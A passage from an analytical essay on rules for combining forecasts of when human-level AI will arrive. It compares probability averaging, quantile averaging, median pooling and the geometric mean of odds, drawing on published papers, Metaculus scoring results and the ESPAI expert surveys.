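The result puts 60% of its probability between 2045 and 2060, a period in which neither Anna nor Ben sees any chance of arrival. Whether this is absurd depends on why they disagree. If they share a theory, for example that the milestone needs a certain amount of computing power, one may have guessed the amount too low and the other too high, and the true date could easily lie between their forecasts. But if Anna thinks current methods will succeed and Ben thinks they will fail, a date in the 2050s fits neither theory, and probability averaging describes the situation better.

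Year averaging also leaves disagreement between the forecasters out of the combined spread. The combined range from 10% to 90% is 20 years wide, the mean of Anna's 8 years and Ben's 32. The 45-year gap between their medians adds nothing to this width. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, describes the same effect in terms of density. At each quantile, the combined density is the harmonic mean of the individual densities. Anna has 10% of her belief in each year of her decade, and Ben has 2.5% in each of his forty years. The harmonic mean is 4% per year, which spreads the full 100% over 25 years.

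Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, point out that this rule doesn't give a unique date when a forecaster's curve has a flat stretch, because a whole range of years then corresponds to one probability. If her curve stays at 50% from 2040 to 2060, the calculation could use any year in that range. The definition of a quantile used here takes the first year, but the combined date can then jump if her belief shifts slightly.

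Taylor and Meng propose averaging the curves along a slanted line, as a compromise between averaging probabilities (vertically) and averaging years (horizontally). The analyst chooses the angle that would have worked best on past forecasts. Taylor and Meng had 52 series of weekly Covid deaths to learn from, but human-level AI will arrive at most once, so an analyst would have to use an angle chosen from forecasts on another subject.

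### The same mean but less spread

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that averaging forecasters' probabilities for each year and averaging the years they give for each probability always produce combined forecasts with the same mean, and that averaging the years produces the lower variance.

Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and look up the years at which Anna and Ben reach probability u. To simulate year averaging, record the midpoint of the two years. To simulate probability averaging, toss a coin and record either Anna's year or Ben's. Over many tosses, the recorded years average out to the midpoint, so the two rules have the same mean. But the coin adds variation of its own:

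Var(probability averaging) = Var(year averaging) + average over u of (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))² / 4.

The last term is a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two people have the same curve. For Anna and Ben, the equation is 577 = 52 + 525, in squared years. Both combined forecasts have a mean of 2057.5, but the standard deviation is 24 years under probability averaging and about 7 under year averaging. The same argument applies to a larger group, with a random choice among all the members replacing the coin.

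The theorem concerns variance, so it doesn't guarantee that year averaging gives a narrower version of any particular interval, such as the one from 10% to 90%. Taylor and Meng's results on intervals rely on extra assumptions, including that all forecasters' curves have the same symmetric shape and the same width. The comparison also requires every forecaster to have a finite mean, which excludes anyone who gives "never" any probability. Less spread is an advantage only if the wider forecast was too wide.

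### Underconfidence from well-calibrated forecasters

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated.

Suppose half of all AI milestones arrive before their deadlines. For each milestone, two forecasters see independent clues, each right 80% of the time, so each calibrated forecaster says either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%, but two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than one. Both clues point to arrival for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the milestones that arrive on time, and for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of those that don't. The correct probability is 64/68, or 94%.

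Gneiting and Ranjan extend the result to whole curves with a short argument. Suppose several forecasters predict the dates of many milestones, and an analyst records how high each person's cumulative curve stood when each milestone arrived. If a forecaster is calibrated, a milestone is as likely to arrive in the lowest tenth of her curve as in any other tenth, so over time her heights spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 1/12. The height of the averaged curve is the mean of the individual heights. If every forecaster is calibrated but their heights do not always coincide, this mean has a variance smaller than 1/12. Arrivals therefore cluster around the middle of the averaged curve and fall in its tails too rarely, which means that the curve is too wide.

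*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, concludes from this that recruiting forecasters with different views may improve a group's single best estimate while making its probabilities worse, because the disagreement widens the combined curve. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend adjusting the averaged probabilities afterwards with a function fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, but for AI arrival dates an analyst has hardly any outcomes to use.

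The proof assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, which is probably true in few surveys. Anna and Ben cannot both be calibrated in any useful sense, since at least one of them is certain of something false. If individual curves are too narrow, widening them is an improvement, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why averaging probabilities has done well in practice.

### One person who doubts it will ever happen

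Suppose nine forecasters are certain the milestone will arrive eventually, and each has a median of 20 years from now. Dora, the tenth, gives it a 40% chance of ever arriving. Her cumulative probability never reaches 50%, so her median is infinite, and so is the mean of the ten medians. The mean would still be infinite if ten thousand more people with medians of 20 years were added.

The damage extends beyond the median. Dora has no year for any probability above 40%, so the year-averaged curve cannot rise above 40% either. The rules give these chances that the milestone ever arrives:

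| Rule | Combined chance of arrival at any date |
|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 94% |
| Year averaging | 40% |
| Median pooling | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 100% |

Under year averaging, the combined probability can't exceed the highest probability given by Dora, the most doubtful of the ten forecasters. Her doubts don't affect this limit under median pooling or the geometric mean of odds. Of these four methods, only probability averaging gives her forecast one-tenth of the weight in setting the limit.

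An analyst can avoid the infinity by entering some large number for "never", but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. With the 100,000,000 years that ESPAI's analysts used in 2023, the mean of the ten medians is about ten million years. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to large values, is 94 years. Using 1,000,000 years instead would lower the geometric mean to 59 years.

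### Taking the middle value

Median pooling uses the middle value across people instead of the mean. Suppose Clara joins Anna and Ben, and spreads her belief evenly from 2030 to 2100. Her probability always lies between Ben's and Anna's, so the combined curve is Clara's, with 10% by 2037, 50% by 2065 and 90% by 2093. Anna could become certain that the milestone will arrive next year, and Ben that it will take a thousand years, without changing the combined forecast. This protects the result from careless or eccentric answers, but it also discards whatever Anna and Ben know.

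To combine forecasts, an analyst can take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski writes in a footnote to his reanalysis of the ESPAI data that the two methods probably always agree, except in some degenerate cases, but that he has no proof. There is a short proof for an odd number of forecasters.

Suppose n = 2m + 1 people make forecasts. Person i gives probability Fᵢ(t) to arrival by year t, and Qᵢ(p) is the first year in which that probability reaches p. If the probability never reaches p, Qᵢ(p) counts as later than every year.

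1. A cumulative curve cannot fall, so Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
2. The middle one of the n probabilities for year t is at least p exactly when m + 1 or more people have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p.
3. By step 1, those are the same people who have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
4. At least m + 1 people have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t exactly when the middle one of the n years is t or earlier.

So the median probability for year t is at least p exactly when the median year for p is no later than t. Taking the median probability for each year therefore gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, even if some people's curves have flat stretches or stop below 100%. Taylor and Meng prove that taking the median along a slanted line also gives this curve.

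With an even number of people there are two middle values, and analysts normally take their mean. The equality then fails. For Anna and Ben alone, the median is the ordinary mean, so taking the median of their probabilities is the same as probability averaging, which gives 50% for arrival by 2040, and taking the median of their years is the same as year averaging, which gives 0%. An analyst can restore the equality by using the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle years, since the proof works for any fixed place in the ranking. For Anna and Ben, this returns Ben's forecast. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually so close that the choice makes no difference.

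Median pooling is an extreme form of trimming, in which the analyst drops the highest and lowest few probabilities for each year and averages the rest. Dropping none gives probability averaging, and dropping all but the middle one gives the median. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) show in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that for independent, calibrated experts the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities. Taylor and Meng report that the median distribution is still too wide, though by less than the mean.

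### Medians that don't add up to 100%

Medians cause trouble when people divide their belief among several periods and the analyst takes the median for each period separately:

| | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | After 2060 or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent 2 | 10% | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Respondent 3 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
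| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The total can also be too high. If each respondent gave 10% to a different period and 45% to each of the other two, the medians would add up to 135%.

Taking medians of the cumulative probabilities avoids this problem. The three respondents give 70%, 10% and 20% to arrival by 2040, and 90%, 80% and 30% to arrival by 2060. The medians are 20% and 80%, so the three periods get 20%, 60% and 20%, which add up to 100%. But the middle period gets 60% even though two of the three respondents gave it 20% or less. Subtracting two points on a median-pooled curve therefore does not generally give the median respondent's probability for the years between them.

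### Averaging the odds

A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9. To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst multiplies everyone's odds for a year together, takes the nth root, and converts the result O back to a probability:

O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), F = O / (1 + O).

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Gneiting and Ranjan study a general formula, h(F) = mean of h(Fᵢ), that covers both this rule and probability averaging, where the Fᵢ are the individual probabilities and F is the combined one. The formula gives probability averaging when h leaves the probability unchanged, and the geometric mean of odds when h is the logarithm of the odds.

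The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive than the mean probability to very small and very large probabilities. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The mean probability falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the probability implied by the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The combined forecast should reflect the lower figure if the forecaster who said 0.1% had good reasons to go ten times lower than 1%, but not if she was only overconfident.

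The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the arithmetic mean when someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and cannot tell which of them to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, compared with a geometric mean of 3.2%. The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and both are equally likely to be the one who is. The geometric mean is easier to defend when both experts have real but incomplete evidence, because extreme odds then usually mean that someone has strong evidence.

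The rule fails for Anna's and Ben's forecasts. Until 2040, Ben gives 0%, which is odds of zero, and multiplying Anna's odds by zero gives zero. The combined probability therefore stays at 0% for ten years after Anna first expects the milestone, however confident she becomes. From 2040 to 2060, Anna's odds are infinite and Ben's are zero, so their product is undefined. Once Ben's probability rises above 0% after 2060, the combined probability is 100% because Anna's odds are still infinite.

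A common fix is to cap extreme answers, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1% and lowering everything above 99% to 99%, but the result depends on the cap the analyst chooses. For arrival by 2035, where Anna gives 50% and Ben gives 0%, caps of 1% and 99% produce a combined forecast of 9%. Caps of 0.1% and 99.9% produce 3%, and caps of 10% and 90% produce 25%, the same as probability averaging.

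### Why no rule has every desirable property

A better formula would not solve all of these problems, because some reasonable requirements contradict each other. Consider two other forecasters:

| | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2045 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Felix | 20% | 20% | 60% |

One requirement for a combining rule is that the combined probability for a period depend only on the probabilities people give to that period. Another is that the order of combining and updating not matter. If 2035 begins and the milestone has not arrived, the analyst should get the same result whether she updates the combined forecast or combines Emma's and Felix's updated forecasts.

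Probability averaging meets the requirement about periods but not the one about updating. After the news, Emma gives 15/20, or 75%, to arrival in the next decade, and Felix gives 20/80, or 25%, so their average is 50%. If the analyst averages the original forecasts first, she gets 50%, 17.5% and 32.5% for the three periods, and after the news she gives 17.5/50, or 35%, to arrival in the next decade. The results differ because Felix had given a long wait four times the probability that Emma had. Updating the combined forecast therefore shifts weight towards him, while averaging the updated forecasts weights both people equally.

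If everyone in a repeated survey updated perfectly and nothing happened except that a year passed, the new combined forecast could still differ from the old combined forecast updated for that year. Readers might mistake the difference for a change of opinion about AI.

The analyst can satisfy the updating requirement by taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each period and scaling the results to add up to 100%. This gives 54%, 23% and 23%, and the chance of arrival in the decade after the news is 50% whether she combines or updates first. But the result depends on how she divides the future into periods. If she merges the last two periods before combining, the chance of arrival before 2035 drops from 54% to 50%, although neither Emma nor Felix has changed that probability.

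If the geometric mean of odds is applied to the cumulative curves year by year, the result no longer depends on the choice of periods, but the method loses its advantage in updating. The combined forecast is 50% by 2035 and 78% by 2045. Given the news that AI has not arrived by 2035, this implies a 56% chance of arrival in the following decade instead of 50%.

The only kind of formula that meets both requirements uses one forecaster's probabilities and ignores the rest. When an analyst splits a period in two, the combined probabilities of the parts must add up to that of the whole. If there are at least three periods, and the combined probability for each depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that period, only weighted averages always add up. A weighted average fails on updating for the same reason as before, unless one forecaster has all the weight. An analyst who combines several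 people's forecasts in this way must therefore choose which requirement to give up. Christian Genest and James Zidek surveyed conflicts of this kind in a 1986 review of methods for combining probability distributions.

### The rules applied to the 2023 survey

Year averaging was never a real option for ESPAI. These are the mean and median numbers of years that the fixed-probabilities half gave in 2023, from Adamczewski's tables:

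| Probability | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
| 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

A few people who answered "never" produce the largest means. Roughly 390 respondents answered about FAOL in this format, so three such answers would account for nearly all of the 784,000. For HLMI, nobody can have answered "never" to the 50% question, because one such answer would have pushed the mean above 100,000 years. A few very distant dates still make the HLMI mean 65 times the median.

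Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of years, but found it had much the same problems as the geometric mean of odds. That left probability averaging, which Grace and colleagues had used, and median pooling.

He compared the two on HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations, and found the same pattern in all six. The median-pooled curve starts below the averaged one and later overtakes it, so it rises over a shorter period. The reason can be seen in FAOL, where a large majority of respondents' curves are at very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, and a minority with high ones raises the mean but not the median. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most of the curves are close to certainty, while a minority of lower ones keeps the mean down.

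Adamczewski's preferred curve uses median pooling, but it also merges HLMI with FAOL, so a reader who sets it beside the earlier results sees two changes at once:

| Milestone | Rule | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Probability averaging | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Probability averaging | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median pooling | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

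It would be easy to conclude that median pooling delays HLMI by 26 years, from 2047 to 2073. But Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the two milestones apart, his method and the earlier one give very similar 50% dates. Nearly all of the 26 years therefore comes from adding the FAOL answers. (He also replaced the gamma curves with interpolated ones, which hardly affects the combined result.)

The published dates also show what the rule does when the merging stays the same. Merging with equal weights under probability averaging simply means taking the mean of the HLMI and FAOL curves. By 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at 50%, so the merged curve would be at 65%. The median-pooled curve has already passed 80% in 2103. For other years, the table gives only one curve's value exactly and limits the other, which is enough to bound the dates:

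| Date for the merged milestones | Probability averaging | Median pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | between 2031 and 2047 | 2048 |
| 50% | between 2051 and 2110 | 2073 |
| 80% | between 2110 and 2843 | 2103 |

Median pooling gives a later 20% date and an earlier 80% date than probability averaging would. The two dates are 55 years apart with median pooling, and would be at least 63 years and possibly several centuries apart with probability averaging. The bounds are too wide to show whether median pooling also changes the 50% date.

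Researchers don't broadly agree, though the 55-year span might suggest they do. For 2048, when the merged curve stands at 20%, a quarter of the individual curves are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the individual curves runs from 25% to 100%. Averaging probabilities widens the combined curve to reflect part of this disagreement, but median pooling does not, so Adamczewski plots the middle half of the individual curves as a shaded band. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and says he chose it only because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities.

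He could not apply the geometric mean of odds directly. In almost every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values, and many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves. Rounding also favours early arrival. A computer can store a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so high probabilities are rounded to 100% sooner than low ones are rounded to 0%.

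Adamczewski therefore tried the geometric mean of odds with extreme answers capped at various levels. For both HLMI and FAOL, a cap at about 10% and 90% gave roughly the same curve as averaging the probabilities. In effect, averaging treats a forecast of 0.1% much like one of 10%. He finds that cap extreme, because the survey asks half of its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates, and it makes little sense to then disbelieve any answer more extreme than those. He does not recommend a looser cap for the headline result either, because the result depends heavily on a number that the analyst has to make up.

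## Evidence on which combining rule forecasts better

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same result for years and for probabilities, but this consistency is not evidence of its accuracy. Forecasts of human-level AI have no track record, so analysts can instead compare the rules' accuracy on past forecasts for the many other questions whose outcomes are now known.

### Yes-or-no questions

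The largest such test uses 899 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by about the end of 2021. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The log score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, recent forecasts count more |
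|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

The rules rank in the same order in every column, but the differences are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improves the Brier score of probability averaging by 0.016, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of odds. On a later set of 330 questions, with recent forecasts weighted more, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and probability averaging 0.094.

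A rule can also win such a test by accident. In an earlier run on 847 questions, the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves scored 0.114, slightly better than the 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds. That rule is inconsistent, because its chances of "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%. It combines forecasts of 1% and 30% into a 5% chance of "yes", and the matching forecasts of 99% and 70% into an 83% chance of "no". It did well because it gives low probabilities and Metaculus users at the time tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". The advantage disappeared when the test was later rerun.

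### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

The last row of the table uses a correction called extremising, in which the analyst raises the combined odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84% and one of 30% becomes 16%.

Ville Satopää and colleagues tested this in 2014 on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. According to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*, the power with the best Brier score lay between 1.161 and 3.921, and the extremised rule beat the mean, the median and two more elaborate methods. That range is wide enough to turn a 70% forecast into anything from 73% to 97%.

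*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) attributes the benefit of extremizing to differences in the information forecasters hold. For example, if two forecasters have independent clues, each right 80% of the time, and both say 80%, their odds are each 4 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, which is the correct probability. If both had read the same clue, 80% would already be correct, and squaring the odds would make the forecast overconfident. The right power therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. AI researchers who read the same papers probably share a lot of evidence, but no survey measures how much.

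Extremising can move a forecast the wrong way. Suppose only one milestone in ten arrives before its deadline, and the clues are as reliable as before. A forecaster whose clue points to arrival should now say 31%. If two independent clues both point to arrival, the combined forecast should be 64%, but squaring the odds of the 31% forecast lowers it to 16%.

The remedy is to push the combined forecast away from the baseline instead of from 50%. If B is the baseline odds and O the combined odds, the adjusted odds are B × (O/B)^d, which gives the correct 64% here. In 2021, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a value for the power d that analysts don't have to fit to past data. It is about 1.29 for two forecasters and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. They assumed that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before, and they worked with estimates of quantities,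 so applying it to odds is an extrapolation. Even so, it scored 0.111 on the 899 Metaculus questions with a baseline of 50% and recent forecasts weighted more. It scored 0.106 with a baseline of 36%, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", but nobody knew that share in advance.

Extremising with too high a power makes forecasts worse, though the Brier score may not show it. On the 847 questions, a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386, because the log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Extremising also helps less once forecasters stop being underconfident, as Metaculus users apparently did over time.

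Theory alone cannot settle which rule forecasts better, because the best rule depends on what experts report. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case error when combining reports into a single estimate of a quantity with known limits. They also assumed that each extra expert adds less than the last. When experts report medians, the best rule moves their average towards the middle of the possible range, nine-tenths of the way for ten experts. When they report only 10% and 90% quantiles, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than ignoring the reports and using the midpoint of the range, even with just two experts. Real experts are presumably more useful than that, but showing it requires a track record.

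### Averaging curves in epidemic forecasts

Yes-or-no questions cannot be used to test year averaging, because it needs whole distributions. Epidemiologists have compared quantile averaging, which is equivalent to year averaging, with probability averaging for forecasts of cases, deaths and hospital admissions.

In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Four models predicted the total number of cases over a year and the number in the worst week. The models used different transmission rates, and in one version of the test they also differed in whether immunity wears off. Howerton and colleagues then generated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten possible futures and scored the combined curves with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier score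 over every possible threshold.

When the models differed on immunity, probability averaging gave the better forecast of total cases for 84% of the outcomes. Quantile averaging produced a forecast that peaked between those of the two groups of models, at a number of cases to which neither group gave a high probability. For forecasts of the worst week, which comes before immunity has time to fade, quantile averaging was better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

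As with Anna and Ben, the better rule in the simulation depended on whether the forecasts came from one shared theory or from rival ones. Howerton and colleagues advise choosing between the rules on this basis when there are no outcomes to test them against. For AI dates, that seems to favour probability averaging, since people disagree about whether current methods can work at all. But the simulation could hardly have produced a different result, because its designers had built the rival theories and the true outcomes into it.

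Forecasts scored against real outcomes provide stronger evidence. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023), Howerton, Contamin and colleagues scored 14 rounds of projections from four to nine teams each, counting only weeks in which the scenario's assumptions roughly held. Averaging probabilities after dropping the highest and lowest values beat both plain probability averaging and the median of the quantiles. A typical single model's 95% intervals for weekly cases contained the outcome only 40% of the time, compared with 79% for the combined forecast. Because the individual models' intervals were far too narrow, the extra width from probability averaging was an advantage.

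A newer comparison, published in January 2026 in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, covers two seasons of US forecasts of influenza admissions. The weighted interval score penalises both wide intervals and misses, and lower is better:

| Rule | Weighted interval score | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 34.4 | 96.0% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 81.1% |
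| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 77.9% |

An earlier version of the study, also titled *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, ranked the median of quantiles first and probability averaging second, so the result is less secure than it appears in the table. The comparison also depends on curve fitting, because the teams submitted quantiles. To average probabilities, the software must first fit a smooth curve through each team's quantiles and add tails, which follow a normal distribution unless the user picks another. The official US influenza forecasts still use the unweighted median, which *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (2026) describes as robust in earlier seasons.

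### Metaculus's record on AI

An older Metaculus analysis compares two rules on the site's resolved AI questions. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were more accurate, and extremises the result.

| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 questions about a number or date (CRPS) |
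|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The more elaborate rule forecast better on yes-or-no questions and worse on the others. Commenting on the results, a member of Metaculus's staff explained that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased this overconfidence. Questions that ask for an arrival date are not yes-or-no questions, so a correction that has done well on yes-or-no questions could make forecasts of arrival dates less accurate.

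Sixty-four questions is also a very small sample. Metaculus calculated that if the Community Prediction's probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, it would still have scored worse than 0.207 by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

### Scoring the 2016 ESPAI milestones

The 2016 ESPAI asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code, and Levermore (2023) scored the median answers for AI Impacts, using several assumptions. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Since outsiders can't observe that, Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, a year after that point. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and put the true number between 7 and 15 with 90% confidence.

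He also needed a probability for 5.5 years from answers that gave only the dates for 10%, 50% and 90%. He rounded down to the nearest of those three probabilities, so a task with a 10% date of 5 years and a 50% date of 10 years counted as 10%. He counted anything below 10% as 10%. The resulting Brier score was 0.21.

Levermore considered the rounding unfair to the experts, but it made almost no difference. Joining the points in his table with straight lines instead of rounding gives a score of 0.22. The experts then do better on tasks that AI achieved and worse on others, such as winning at Angry Birds, where rounding had lowered a mistaken forecast of 80% to 50%. Verdicts on whether AI had achieved individual tasks mattered more. When Levermore changed two of them, the score moved from 0.19 to 0.21.

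The experts' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Levermore also found that they would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times sooner (0.29) or 1.5 times later (0.26 or 0.27; he gives both). But someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI achieved, would also have scored 0.21. The experts' answers implied about nine successes, so they were close on the overall pace. They were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. By Levermore's assessment, AI advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

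Levermore scored only medians, so his analysis doesn't compare combining rules. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers because the earliest fixed-years horizon, 10 years, did not end until 2026, so his analysis doesn't compare question formats either. An analyst could now score both formats on the same tasks, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because whichever format gave the later dates would look better if the decade's progress was slow. The median probability that AI would write a top-forty hit within 10 years was 50% in the fixed-probabilities format and 27.5% in the fixed-years format. The Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.53 respectively if AI managed it in time, and 0.25 and 0.08 if it didn't.

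### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In a LEAP survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It also reports that in earlier work both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

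A reader noted below the article that the score came from only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% would have been about two. The sample is small, but it is hard to attribute a result four or five years ahead of the forecast to luck alone.

A mean might have done somewhat better than a median here. Forecasters disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030, and a mean gives those high forecasts more influence. It would have done worse on a question where the high forecasts were wrong.

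Judging forecasts of a record score before their target date can also mislead, because only underestimates can be proved wrong by then. The record can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in January but cannot prove too high until the year is over.

### Why distant dates remain open

A similar bias affects arrival dates when only the milestones that have already arrived are scored. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a median of 20 years, with a constant hazard. After five years about 16 of them will have arrived, all at least 15 years before her median. An analyst who scored only those 16 would wrongly conclude that her dates were much too late and would favour whichever rule gave earlier ones. Levermore avoided this by including the tasks that AI had not yet achieved, but he could still test only the first few years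 of each curve.

Forecasts for the next few weeks or years may also have different errors from forecasts for 2060. Weather forecasters can correct for such errors because they can compare past forecasts with what happened. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes how to combine two forecasts of when an event will happen, using weights that the analyst usually estimates from past forecasts and observations. Analysts can't estimate weights this way for forecasts of human-level AI, because it has not yet arrived.

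Nor does a large survey make up for this, because respondents share many of their errors. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 0.55σ², and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.50σ². The milestones are also linked. One advance in language models can resolve several questions at once, so 32 tasks provide far fewer than 32 independent tests of a combining rule.

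Extremising does not change the best-known number, the 50% date, unless the analyst chooses a baseline other than 50%, because even odds stay even when raised to any power. Using a power of 1.73 on the combined HLMI curve for 2023 would move the 20% date from 2031 to about 2037 and the 80% date from 2110 to about 2087, based on linear interpolation between the published dates, but would leave the 50% date at 2047. If every respondent's dates were ten years too late, the combined 50% date would also be ten years too late under probability averaging, year averaging, median pooling or the geometric mean of odds.

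## Comparing published dates

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against the outcome, so readers compare forecasts with each other, for example one survey round with the previous one, or a survey with a forecasting platform. These comparisons show a difference of opinion only if the event, the forecasters and the method of calculation are the same.

### The ESPAI series

The most quoted series is the 50% date for HLMI from the four rounds of ESPAI:

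| Round | Respondents | Publication venues | 50% date for HLMI | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 years |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio lists 2059 for the 2022 round, the date AI Impacts first published. The paper by Grace and colleagues gives the date as 2060 but also describes the combined 2022 forecast as 37 years, which works out to 2059.

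Portfolio sums up the series as a horizon that shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 come from the forecast date moving from 2061 to 2042. The distinction matters most between 2016 and 2022, when the horizon shrank by seven years but the date moved only one year earlier.

Neither number exactly measures how much researchers changed their minds. A forecaster who learns nothing in eight years except that the milestone has not arrived should still revise her curve, because the probability she assigned to those years must move to later ones. If her old curve gave a 10% chance of arrival by then, her new 50% date is the year in which the old curve reached 55%. Suppose her 50% date in 2016 was 2061, 45 years away. If she assumed a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arrival each year if it has not already happened, the date would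 still be 45 years away in 2024, at 2069. If she had ruled out arrival before 2024, it would have stayed at 2061. A new date of 2042 is therefore a revision of 27 years in the first case and 19 in the second.

The series records people's opinions, and a researcher who expected her own date to keep moving earlier would have good reason to move it now. The trend is therefore not a reliable guide to later forecasts. If it continued at the pace of the past eight years, the time between a forecast and its predicted arrival date would fall to zero around 2030.

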